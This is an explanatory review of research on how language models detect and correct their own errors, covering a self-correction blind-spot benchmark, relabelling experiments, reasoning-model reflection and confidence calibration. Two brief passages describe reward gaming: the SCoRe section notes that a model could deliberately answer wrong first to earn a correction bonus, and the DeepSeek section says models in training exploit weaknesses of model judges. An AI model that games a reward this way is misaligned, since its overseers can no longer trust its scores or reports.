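The blind spot is 0 if the model does equally well whether the error is in the user's message or its own reply, and 1 if it never corrects an error in its own reply. On very easy questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error came from the user and 42.7% when it was in its own reply, a blind spot of 57%. Because the measure is a ratio, a large blind spot can come from a modest difference. On the hardest questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 38% and 8%, a blind spot of 79%, although the gap of 30 points was about half of Sonnet's.

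Tsui used three sets of questions. The first has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A or which of two numbers is larger. The second has 1,313 school arithmetic problems. GPT-4.1 put a mistake into the worked solution of each, and a second model confirmed that the mistake led to a wrong answer. The third has 448 solutions containing real mistakes by language models. One problem asks how many ways five Democrats, five Republicans and an independent can sit at a round table with each party together. The solution counts 60 ways of ordering the Democrats when there are 120, does the same for the Republicans, and gets 7,200 seatings instead of 28,800.

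Tsui tested 14 openly available non-reasoning models and found an average blind spot of 64.5%. The table gives the models' average accuracy and the blind spot for each set, calculated from those averages.

| Questions | Error in user's message | Error in own reply | Error in own reply, then "Wait" | Blind spot without "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% | 45% |
| School arithmetic | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% | 79% |
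| Real mistakes by language models | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% | 68% |

Individual models differed widely from the averages. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 98% of the errors in its own reply, while Mistral Small corrected 4% and Qwen3 14B fewer than 1%. On school arithmetic, the best of the 14 models corrected 58%.

The two versions also differ in where the error appears. A wrong statement in a user's message gives the model a whole new reply in which to respond, and a question followed by a doubtful answer looks like a request to check the answer, whereas a wrong statement in the model's own reply may look like a finished answer. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of a statement's label from the effect of its position in the conversation, and so makes no claim about authorship.

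### "Wait"

When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's own reply, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. Writers who follow a claim with "Wait" usually go on to question it, so a model that continues such text is likely to do the same. Tsui concludes that the models already had the ability to correct these errors but did not use it.

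Tsui traces the cause to training. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on examples of good answers. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" in these examples. In five ordinary collections, at least 95% of the examples contained no more than one such word, and most contained none. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. People who write or rate example answers prefer polished ones, so most models are trained on few answers that go wrong and then recover.

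To test this explanation, Tsui retrained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models, most of which contain corrections. The blind spot fell by 76.0% on average.

| Questions | Own reply, before | Own reply, after | User's message, before | User's message, after | Blind spot, before | Blind spot, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 14% | 62% | 80% | 68% | 83% | 9% |
| School arithmetic | 2% | 36% | 65% | 56% | 97% | 35% |
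| Real mistakes by language models | 2% | 23% | 18% | 30% | 89% | 21% |

Part of the fall in the blind spot came from the retrained model getting worse at correcting the user's errors on the first two sets, which also shrinks the ratio. If that accuracy had stayed the same, the blind spot would have fallen to 22% and 44% on those sets rather than to 9% and 35%. The model still got much better at correcting errors in its own replies. More than 98% of the training examples had nothing to do with mathematics, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of reconsidering rather than new arithmetic.

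Tsui also looked for the effect inside two small models. A model represents the text it has read so far as long lists of numbers. Tsui recorded these numbers at the end of each error, averaged the difference between errors in the model's own reply and errors in the user's message, and then subtracted that difference while the model was reading an error in its own reply. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on school arithmetic from 2% to as much as 31%, a little under half of what the model achieved when the user had made the error. A random change of the same size had almost no effect. "Wait" barely shifted the numbers in this direction, so it seems to work differently. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) proposes another explanation for the blind spot, based on how errors spread through attention, the mechanism by which each new word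 draws on earlier ones.

However, Tsui added "Wait" only where there was an error, so the word was a kind of external feedback that something was wrong and roughly where. Because every item in the benchmark contained an error, the results don't show how many right answers "Wait" would have made wrong. A model that reconsidered everything it wrote would do very well on this test but might do badly in use.

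### Changing only the label

Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues ran a more controlled version of the experiment in *The Self-Correction Illusion* (June 2026). They tested nine models on arithmetic and logic puzzles, in 12 combinations of model and task. Each model wrote its reasoning as a series of labelled thoughts, and the researchers added a false one, such as "5 × 16 = 96". They let the model continue and kept only the problems where it failed to correct the claim, 30 for each combination.

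They then told the model to audit its reasoning and identify and correct any wrong intermediate result. In every condition except the baseline, they also repeated the false claim verbatim under a new label: a user's message, a user's message starting with "Wait", the output of a calculator, or an entry in a block marked "memory". Another model judged whether the reply explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

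At least one new label significantly increased the rate of explicit correction in 10 of the 12 combinations, or nine after correcting for multiple comparisons. In those 10, the best label raised the rate by 23 to 93 percentage points. On one set of logic puzzles, Llama 3.3 70B never identified the false claim when it appeared only in the model's own thoughts, but identified it in 28 of 30 problems when a user's message repeated it. In the two combinations with no significant increase, the models had already identified 67% and 77% of the false claims without a new label.

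Repeating a claim also draws attention to it, so Chen and colleagues tried repeating it as another of the model's thoughts. In Qwen 2.5 72B, this raised explicit correction from 17% to only 23%, compared with 70% for the memory label. Warning the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors didn't help either. They conclude that the models could check the claim but had no practised way of treating part of their own reasoning as a separate statement they could reject.

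The wording of the label mattered as well as the role it assigned. When the researchers replaced "memory" with a meaningless string of letters in the same position, Qwen identified 30% of the false claims, about as many as when they put the claim in brackets (33%). Much of the effect in Qwen therefore came from the word "memory", which suggests stored information that may need checking, rather than from the claim coming from outside.

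With the original label, the two models tested on arithmetic reached the right final answer in 70% and 77% of problems, although they rarely or never mentioned the false claim. New labels changed these figures by between −13 and +17 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. With the memory label, Llama 3.3 70B identified 87% of the false claims, but only 57% of its final answers were right. With the calculator label, it identified 3% of the false claims, and 87% of its final answers were right. Each figure is based on 30 problems, so a 13-point difference is only four problems, and the test could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

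These models therefore recovered from most of the planted claims without saying so, just as people often correct a stray eye movement without noticing it. The task may have made this easy. The researchers added each false claim to reasoning that was otherwise the model's own, so ignoring it may sometimes have been enough. Silent correction is a problem mainly when someone else needs to know about the error, for example because another program has already used the wrong figure.

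In a separate test, the label did affect final answers. The researchers planted false claims in arithmetic problems that Qwen had solved correctly. Qwen adopted the false claim in its final answer about 83% of the time when the claim appeared among its own thoughts, and at most 3% of the time when the claim came from outside. This test may have differed from the main experiment because its instructions were more neutral. The main experiment called for an audit, which could have prompted the model to recalculate the answer whatever the label.

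The main experiment also gave the models a lot of help. The researchers knew which claim was false and repeated it, so the models didn't have to locate the error. The researchers also didn't relabel any correct claims, so the damage rate is unknown.

### Planted errors and natural ones

In both experiments, most of the evidence that models have an unused ability to correct themselves comes from errors that the experimenters supplied. The model often would not have made these errors itself, so if it works out the step again, it will probably get a different result and have a reason to reject the first. Reworking a step is less likely to reveal the model's own error, because the model has already shown that it can get that step wrong.

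Tsui also tested natural errors, which were wrong answers that three models with seven or eight billion parameters had given to mathematical and factual questions. The blind-spot formula doesn't work here because Tsui selected errors that the models had left uncorrected, which makes *P*(own) zero. Tsui instead put each wrong answer in a user's message to the model that had written it. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of the errors, depending on the model and the questions. The published results add up to 74 corrections out of 988 errors, or 7.5%. By comparison, two of the same models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, corrected 65% and 90% of the planted errors in school arithmetic when those came from the user.

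The questions were also harder, but this explains only part of the difference. When Tsui left out two collections of very difficult problems from one of the sources, the models still corrected only 10.5–12.5% of the errors in the rest of that source.

Tsui describes 4.3–10.8% as a lower bound on the errors a model could have caught, since a model may be able to correct errors that this prompt doesn't lead it to correct. But the figure may also include some corrections that had nothing to do with the label, because a wrong answer in a user's message gives the model a second attempt at the question, which may succeed by itself. Tsui didn't compare the results with asking the question again. For these small models, at least, most natural errors went uncorrected, regardless of who appeared to have made them.

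*Self-Correction Bench* therefore gives only limited support to the common advice to have a model check its work in a new conversation. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends this on the grounds that the work will then reach the model as outside text and the blind spot won't arise, but it doesn't measure the blind spot directly. A new conversation may help with slips that the model can recognise, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

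Training a model to correct planted errors doesn't necessarily teach it to correct its own. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) taught three small models to multiply four-digit numbers and solve four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. They trained one version of each model only on correct solutions. For the other version, a fifth of the solutions contained one to four artificial errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The researchers trained this version to write the admission and the correction, but not the error.

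The second version learned to recognise artificial errors well. The researchers then gave it partial solutions ending in natural errors, made by the first version, which had the same starting point but had been trained without corrections. The Qwen model's recognition rate on Sudoku fell from 94% to 8%, and the Gemma model's rate on multiplication fell from 83% to 20%. On multiplication, the Qwen model still recognised 78% of the natural errors, but it corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of the artificial ones. Overall accuracy rose by less than five points on multiplication, and by about ten points on Sudoku in two of the three models.

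For each of 100 natural multiplication errors per model, Wu and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial errors at the same point in the calculation. At least one matched the natural error exactly in 95–99% of cases, so the artificial errors did not simply look different from the natural ones. The researchers conclude that the models had not learned to recognise errors in the contexts where they tend to make them. Even when the Qwen model recognised a natural error, it often wrote the same wrong step again.

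These results don't contradict Tsui's retraining experiment, because Tsui tested the retrained model on errors made by other models or an experimenter, not on its own. The training examples also differed, since Tsui's came from reasoning models correcting themselves and Wu and colleagues generated theirs by rule. Wu and colleagues' models had only 1–1.5 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger ones. The study's "natural" errors also came from a twin of the model under test, not from the model itself.

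### Recovery within a single answer

Some models do recover from errors in their own replies without being prompted. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven models begin solving mathematical problems and stopped each after 100 tokens (words or parts of words). A separate model then altered the reasoning, for example by moving a decimal point or changing multiplication to division. The original model continued from the altered text with no indication that it had been changed.

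In one problem, Eliza earns $10 an hour for the first 40 hours of the week and 1.2 times as much for overtime. The altered text gave the overtime multiplier as 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B wrote that the problem gave it as 1.2, recalculated the overtime rate as $12 an hour and continued with the solution.

On school arithmetic, Llama 3.3 70B reached the right answer in 43% of the altered solutions, compared with 96% without the alteration. Qwen 2.5 72B fell from 95% to 42%. The three smallest models got about 10% right after the alteration, while DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, got 89%. On a harder set of problems, Llama fell from 75% to 52%. Six of the seven models did about equally well on school arithmetic whether they or another model had written the opening.

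Silver and colleagues read these results as evidence that models are better at correcting themselves than the literature suggests. But their figures are not far from Tsui's. In Tsui's test, which planted errors in the model's own replies to the same kind of school arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B reached the right answer 28% of the time and Qwen 2.5 72B 58%. Large models can often recover unprompted, as Silver and colleagues emphasise, and still do better when the error comes from someone else, as Tsui emphasises.

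Silver and colleagues warn that their alterations may have been easier to catch than natural errors. The altered figure for Eliza's overtime rate, for example, contradicted the question. The model only had to reread the question to correct it, which is closer to fixing a slip than to finding a flaw in an argument.

### Disguised arguments in people and models

People also judge their own arguments more strictly when they think someone else made them. In the switching experiments by Trouche and colleagues, people who took their own arguments for a stranger's rejected many of them, the bad ones more often than the good. Relabeling has a similar effect on models, but the designs differ too much to compare the rates. The people judged their own mistakes, so Tsui's test on natural errors is a closer match than the tests on planted ones. They also had the right answer in front of them, whereas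 the models had to work it out. The main analysis excluded everyone who said they had noticed the switch, and the model tests had no comparable exclusion. The people judged both good and bad arguments, so the experiment could show that they became more discerning and not just more critical, whereas Tsui and Chen and colleagues gave their models only errors. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) is a better counterpart on this point. It reports that models were more lenient toward code they had just written than toward the same code in a user's message, especially when the code was wrong.

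## Models trained to reason at length before answering

Tsui argued that the blind spot arises because most models learn from polished answers, which rarely include a mistake and its correction. Reasoning models write long working in which they express doubt about a step, go back and try something else. If Tsui is right, they should be better than ordinary models at catching their own mistakes. Researchers can also search the working for the point where a model catches one.

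### A reward for the right answer

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek started with a model that had only learned to predict text and applied reinforcement learning, in which a program scores what the model writes and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model wrote 16 solutions to each question. The program scored each solution on its layout and on whether the final answer was correct or, for programming questions, whether the code passed a set of tests. It did not score the reasoning that led to the answer.

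A solution's score *r* matters only in comparison with the other 15. Training adjusts the model in proportion to

(*r* − mean of the 16 scores) / (standard deviation of the 16 scores).

Suppose all 16 solutions have the right layout and 4 have the correct answer. Each correct solution gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The model then becomes more likely to write everything in the four correct solutions, including any recheck that happened to correct the answer.

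During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew steadily longer, and it began to check its work and explore other approaches. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common.

DeepSeek published a passage from an intermediate version of its model and called it an "aha moment". The model is solving √(*a* − √(*a* + *x*)) = *x*. It squares both sides twice, reaches an equation in *x*⁴, writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again from the original equation. The algebra printed before the "Wait" is correct, and the model begins its second attempt by repeating it. DeepSeek omitted some lines, which may have contained an error, but in the printed passage the model rechecks its work without correcting anything.

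DeepSeek says that these habits emerged without explicit teaching, but the model's earlier training probably contributed. DeepSeek acknowledges that the original model had learned from web pages containing many answers by OpenAI's models, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does sometimes. DeepSeek also trained the finished product, R1, on thousands of examples chosen for their conversational style, so part of its musing tone was the company's choice.

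During R1-Zero's training, the scoring program found all the errors, and the model never had to report one. The rise in its score therefore doesn't show that it learned to find errors itself, because the score would also have risen if the model had only made fewer mistakes.

### A reward for correcting

A few months earlier, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind had tried to reward correction directly, in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve mathematical problems, then told it that there might be an error and asked for a corrected solution. Before any special training, the model's accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second, because it corrected about 10% of its wrong answers but changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones.

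Training the model on examples of corrections taught it to correct the kind of mistakes in the examples but made it worse at correcting its own, much as Wu and colleagues found with artificial errors. Kumar and colleagues also describe a "behavior collapse", in which the model learns to give its best answer first and then keep it. After one version of the training, accuracy was 55.0% on both attempts, and no answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the second attempt led to the same collapse, because on the training problems a model can get just as much reward by being right the first time and keeping its answer.

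Their method, SCoRe, has two stages to prevent this. In the first, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the untrained model would have written. The model can't raise its score by answering better at the start, so it has to make good use of the second attempt. In the second stage both attempts earn a reward, and the second also earns a bonus of

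α(*r*₂ − *r*₁),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a constant, ideally above 1. The totals for the two attempts are then as follows.

| First attempt | Second attempt | Total without the bonus | Total with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 1 + α |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | 1 − α |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

When α is above 1, correcting a wrong first answer earns more reward than answering correctly both times, so in principle a model could increase its reward by getting its first answer wrong on purpose. There is little sign that this happened. First-attempt accuracy rose to 60.0% on the mathematical problems. On programming problems, for which the researchers trained Gemini 1.0 Pro, it fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, a change too small to mean much.

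After SCoRe training, reviewing raised the model's accuracy on the mathematical problems from 60.0% to 64.4%. In one problem it corrected, the model had to find the remainder when (*n* + 2)(*n* + 4)(*n* + 6) is divided by 7, given that *n* leaves a remainder of 2. It first multiplied 4 × 6 × 8, got 192, and gave the remainder as 1. On the second attempt it replaced the 8 with 1 before multiplying and correctly got 3. When the model was trained without the bonus, reviewing raised accuracy by 2.6 points instead of 4.4, and without the first stage it raised accuracy by 2.2.

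Most of the improvement came from spoiling fewer correct answers. Before training, reviewing repaired the answers to 4.6% of all problems and spoiled the answers to 15.8%. After training, it repaired 5.8% and spoiled 1.4%. The net effect of reviewing improved by 15.6 points, 14.4 of which came from spoiling fewer answers. By the break-even formula, the untrained model would gain from a review only if its first-pass accuracy were below 24%, and the trained model if it were below about 86%. In programming, repairs rose more, from 7.9% to 15.2% of all problems, while spoiled answers fell from 4.9% to 3.0%.

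### After the first answer

A model like R1 writes one long text rather than separate attempts, and in that text it may reach an answer, re-examine it and reach another. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used a second model to mark every place in such a text where an answer appears, and called the text between one answer and the next a reflection. The study collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models, on five sets of mathematical problems.

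The models spent 17% to 48% of their text reflecting after their first answer, which raised their accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. More than 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer.

The 2% figure is a share of all reflections, not a recovery rate, and most reflections follow an answer that is already right and needs no repair. A better measure counts only the wrong first answers as its base. For each of the eight models, repairs minus spoiled answers came to between 7% and 19% of the wrong first answers, averaged over the five problem sets, so the recovery rate must be at least that high. The results differ greatly between easy and hard problems. The table shows them for four of the models on the easiest set, 500 problems from a collection called MATH, and on the 2025 AIME.

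| Model | MATH, first answer | MATH, final answer | Wrong answers removed | AIME, first answer | AIME, final answer | Wrong answers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 85.2% | 90.8% | 38% | 33.8% | 35.4% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% | 67.9% | 70.8% | 9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90.9% | 93.9% | 33% | 74.5% | 77.0% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 95.2% | 98.4% | 67% | 85.8% | 86.2% | 3% |

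The newer version of R1 got rid of two thirds of its wrong first answers on the easy problems, but almost none on the competition problems. The figures for the easy problems are rough, because R1 got only 24 of the 500 first answers wrong. The marking model also made mistakes in about 6% of cases, so some of the "wrong first answers" may have been intermediate results.

The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, even though they had less need to. R1 gave about six answers per solution on the easy set and three on the 2025 AIME.

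*FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results. It compared the first complete solution in a model's working with the later ones, using five open models on the 2025 AIME and on graduate-level science questions. Among wrong first solutions, 92–99% stayed wrong. The paper gives this chance as 75–83%, but those figures are shares of all cases except those where both solutions were right. In every combination of model and test, later solutions changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

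Kang and colleagues, by contrast, found a small net gain from continuing. The difference may be partly due to definitions, since they compared the model's first answer with its final one, so a model that tried a bad alternative and then returned to its first answer was not counted as doing worse. On hard problems, however, both studies found that the benefit of reconsidering a finished answer was close to zero.

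### Before the first answer

Kang and colleagues conclude from these results that training improves reasoning models' first answers but hardly improves their ability to correct themselves. They tested this by training two ordinary models on reasoning models' solutions, cut off after the first answer, the second and so on up to the sixth. The models trained on the most reflection scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the least, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. Reinforcement learning similarly raised the accuracy of one model's first answers by 7.7 points and the contribution of later reflection by only 0.1 points.

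A reasoning model's "first answer" comes late. On average, R1 wrote about 7,200 tokens before its first answer and 3,100 after it. If it made an error in the second line and fixed it in the tenth, the study counts the result as a correct first try. Studies of key presses would miss corrections in the same way if they ignored the twitches that people stop before the key closes. Better first answers would be expected if training had taught a model to catch errors before answering.

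One detail supports Kang and colleagues' view, in that the models trained on more reflection took no longer to reach a first answer, although extra checking should add length. The researchers also varied the share of training solutions in which a reflection had corrected an answer, from none to all, and this made no difference to how often the models corrected their own answers.

The best evidence on corrections made during reasoning comes from an experiment by Jiang and colleagues, who told Qwen3-8B at different points that there was an error in the early part of its working. The model corrected the error 67% of the time when told during its first solution, but only about 5% of the time when told during later solutions, after it had already reached an answer. In those later solutions, it more often refused to change anything or made what the researchers call a fake correction, changing the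 wording while continuing with the same faulty logic. These rates apply to errors the model was told about, and by the later solutions the error also lay much further back in the text.

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) measures recovery without waiting for a complete answer. Its recovery rate is the share of solutions with at least one detected failure that still end in a correct answer. On tasks that reward step-by-step computation, reasoning models recovered at two to three times the rate of ordinary models. On a set of mathematical questions about pictures, both kinds recovered about equally often, and reasoning models scored higher because they made fewer errors. On a test of logical reading, ordinary models recovered more often and scored higher overall. These results support Kang and colleagues on some tasks and contradict them on others.

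Some models reason in internal numbers and write nothing down until they answer. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked which option such a model favoured at each step of a multiple-choice question. In 32% of cases, the model settled on one option for at least three steps and then switched to another. The abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question 72% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and 52% of the switches ended on the right answer. This resembles a person who first thinks of ten cents in the bat-and-ball problem and then has doubts, but a study of the model's answers alone would miss it.

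### Recognising a bad thought and recovering from it

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested detection and recovery separately on the same material. They used five smaller models trained on R1's output, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and four kinds of bad reasoning: empty rambling, a solution to an unrelated question (such as one about photosynthesis when the question was about a polynomial), a solution to a slightly altered question, and a wrong solution to the right question.

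When the researchers showed the models a question and a thought and asked whether the thought was useful, the models mostly recognised the first three kinds. They were bad at recognising wrong solutions to the right question, and much worse at this than at solving the questions from scratch.

The researchers then placed the same thoughts at the start of the models' own reasoning and let them continue. Every model lost accuracy, in the worst case 92% of its normal score. The models often kept reasoning about photosynthesis, even though they could recognise it as irrelevant when asked. After a short irrelevant opening, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest, perhaps because larger models are better at continuing whatever text they are given. Instructing the models to look out for mistakes made almost no difference. Ending the inserted thought with "But wait, let me think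 again" helped more, but when the thought was a wrong solution or a full solution to an altered question, the models recovered to at most about half their normal accuracy.

Yang and colleagues read 30 responses in which the largest model failed after a short irrelevant opening. In 29 of them, the model stopped at least once to reconsider, but it checked only its work on the wrong question. Niessen and colleagues' volunteers made a similar mistake when they applied the wrong rule and then judged their answer by that rule.

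The recognition and recovery tests are not quite comparable, because the recognition instructions told the models which fault to look for, while nothing in the recovery test told them there was a fault. The models also would not have produced the planted thoughts themselves. A reasoning model rarely starts on photosynthesis when asked about polynomials, so the recovery test probably exaggerates how often models fail in this way in normal use.

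The experiment by Weatherhead and colleagues comes closer to normal use because the models reviewed their own work on a task with no single right answer. Eight models, several of them reasoning models, had to write new trick questions like the bat-and-ball problem, without copying any from the research literature. At first only 59 of 256 questions (23%) met the requirements. After the models explained what was wrong with the failed ones and tried again, 44% did. Of the retries that failed, 85% had the same kind of fault as before. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

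The rise from 23% to 44% means that about 27% of the failed questions became acceptable on retry, hardly more than the 23% success rate of first attempts. The results differed between the two versions of the task, though. When the models had to invent questions from scratch, 13% of retries succeeded, compared with 17% of first attempts, so reflection seems not to have helped. When they could adapt existing riddles, the published averages imply that 44% of retries succeeded, compared with 29% of first attempts, which is a real improvement. Even this was correction with outside help, because a panel of three models, all among the eight tested, had already picked out the failed questions. The panel was not very reliable either, as it agreed only moderately with human raters.

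### Whether going back helps

Models that backtrack more often are not always more accurate, and when they are, the backtracking may not be the reason. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) reports that a single early repair often occurs in successful solutions, while late bursts of backtracking tend to occur in wrong ones. Hard problems could cause both the bursts and the wrong answers. To show that backtracking itself affects accuracy, researchers have to add or remove it.

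In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025), researchers trained two versions of a very small model, with half a billion parameters, on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. One version's solutions went straight to the answer, while the other's included one wrong turn and a return to the last good state. After reinforcement learning, the first version solved 20.8% of a set of mathematical problems and the second solved 25.7%. This is fair evidence that learning to backtrack can cause an improvement, though the effect may be different in a large model.

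Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, prevented two small reasoning models from writing "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and some 30 other words that signal second thoughts. The models still checked their work, using other words. The larger model's score rose from 63.7% to 66.0% on a broad set of hard reasoning tasks and from 38.7% to 41.5% on academic questions, but fell from 91.2% to 89.5% on school arithmetic.

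How often a reasoning model writes "wait" is a poor measure of how much checking it does, even though adding the word helps ordinary models. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) blocked "wait" only where the model had low confidence in writing it, which tends to be where it goes on to confirm what it has just said. Five models then wrote 8–19% less, with nearly the same accuracy.

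Letting models undo their steps can also hurt performance. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) tested models on spatial puzzles solved one move at a time, with and without the option to undo moves. With the option, weaker models gained 1.1 to 2.7 points, while the stronger gpt-oss-120b and OLMo 3.1 32B lost 1.8 to 5.8. The stronger models rarely used the option, so undoing good moves is very unlikely to explain their losses. They also did worse whenever the format departed from answering in one go, and adding the undo option may have hurt them because it was a further departure.

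### What the model catches and what the checker catches

Models can also be trained to check their work. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains a model on solutions that contain a wrong step, teaching it to prefer flagging and fixing the step over continuing from it. When the training also taught the model to explain each error, accuracy across four tests was 0.4 to 2.3 points higher than with similar training that only favoured good steps over bad ones. Total gains were generally smaller for recent models, which the paper suggests already corrected themselves more often.

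A formal checker can find errors the model misses. *LogicTrack* (2026) audits a model's reasoning step by step with programs that test logical validity. A small model trained with the method learned to backtrack without such a program. In one example, it derived an irrelevant property, went back and completed the right chain of deductions. But the paper's two examples were chosen to illustrate this ability, so they don't show how often the model catches an irrelevant step.

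When the checker stays in place, a system can recover from errors that the model never notices. Suppose that a checker recognises every right answer and that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

The larger model in Yu and colleagues' study solved 21.6% of the 2024 AIME problems on the first attempt, with no words blocked. If every attempt at every problem had the same independent chance of success, 16 attempts would solve 98% of the problems. The model actually found the right answer to 48.1% of them at least once in 16 attempts. A perfect checker choosing among those attempts would therefore more than double the model's score, even if the model got no better at finding mistakes. But on about half the problems all 16 answers were wrong, so a checker that only rejected answers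 could not have helped.

The checker also has to be hard to exploit. DeepSeek used fixed rules to score mathematics and programming because a model in training learns to exploit the weaknesses of a model that judges its answers. For tasks such as writing, where no reliable rule exists, DeepSeek stopped reinforcement learning after a few hundred steps.

Axiom's agents used Lean to check their work on the classification of finite simple groups, so the finished proof is reliable no matter how many mistakes they made along the way. For the same reason, the proof provides little evidence of how many errors the agents would have caught without Lean.

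## People and models asked how sure they are

A person or model working without a checker has to decide which answers to recheck, and confidence is the obvious guide. Someone who is 99% sure of one answer and 55% sure of another will recheck the second. This saves effort and lowers the risk of changing a right answer to a wrong one. A system that is equally sure of its right and wrong answers can't use confidence to choose between them, so it can either recheck everything, and accept that some right answers will be changed to wrong ones, or recheck nothing.

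### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy on average, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. It discriminates if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A person can have either ability without the other. Suppose Anna and Ben each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Anna says she is 70% sure of every answer. Her calibration is perfect, but her confidence can't be used to find her 30 errors. Ben says 99% for each right answer and 90% for each wrong one. His average confidence is 96%, far above his accuracy, yet anyone who rechecks the answers he rated at 90% will find all his errors.

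A reviewer needs discrimination to choose which answers to check first and calibration to decide when to stop. The break-even formula also applies to single answers. An answer is worth reviewing only if its probability of being right is below *r*/(*r* + *d*), where *r* is the recovery rate and *d* the damage rate. If reviews repair 30% of errors and spoil 10% of right answers, the threshold is 75%. Reviewing all 100 of Ben's answers would repair nine and spoil seven, while reviewing only the 30 he was less sure of would repair nine and spoil none. But if Ben rechecked only the answers he rated below 75%, he would recheck nothing, because his ratings never go below 90%. The formula also assumes that a review repairs confident errors as often as doubtful ones, which is probably too optimistic, given how many people defended ten cents in the bat-and-ball problem.

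### Before and after a quiz

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, compared people's confidence with chatbots' in five studies. In the first two, people and chatbots predicted the winners of American football games and nine Oscars, then estimated how many of their predictions would be right. The chatbots' estimates were about as accurate as people's or more accurate.

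In the other three studies, people and chatbots made a forecast before the task and an estimate after it, so the results show whether doing the task improved their judgment. In one, 164 people guessed what 20 quick sketches depicted. In another, 110 people answered 22 trivia questions with two options each, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. In the third, another 110 answered 30 two-option questions about a university that the researchers did not name, so that nobody could look up the answers. The chatbots did the sketches 30 times each and the quizzes 100 times each. Everyone got a short practice round with feedback before making a forecast, but no feedback in the main round, so any improvement had to come from doing the task.

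The table gives average numbers of right answers. The average miss is the average size of the gap between each participant's forecast or estimate and their actual score, counting overestimates and underestimates alike.

| Task | Who | Forecast | Score | Estimate after | Average miss before | Average miss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
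| | ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 13.5 |
| 22 trivia questions | People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 30 university questions | People | 18.0 | 15.5 | 16.7 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
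| | ChatGPT-4o | 22.7 | 16.3 | 22.9 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.8 | 16.7 | 20.2 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.9 | 19.3 | 20.3 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 18.0 | 14.1 | 17.5 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The average miss matters because overestimates and underestimates cancel out in the other columns. On the trivia questions, people's average forecast was almost exactly right, but individual forecasts were off by 3.5 questions on average.

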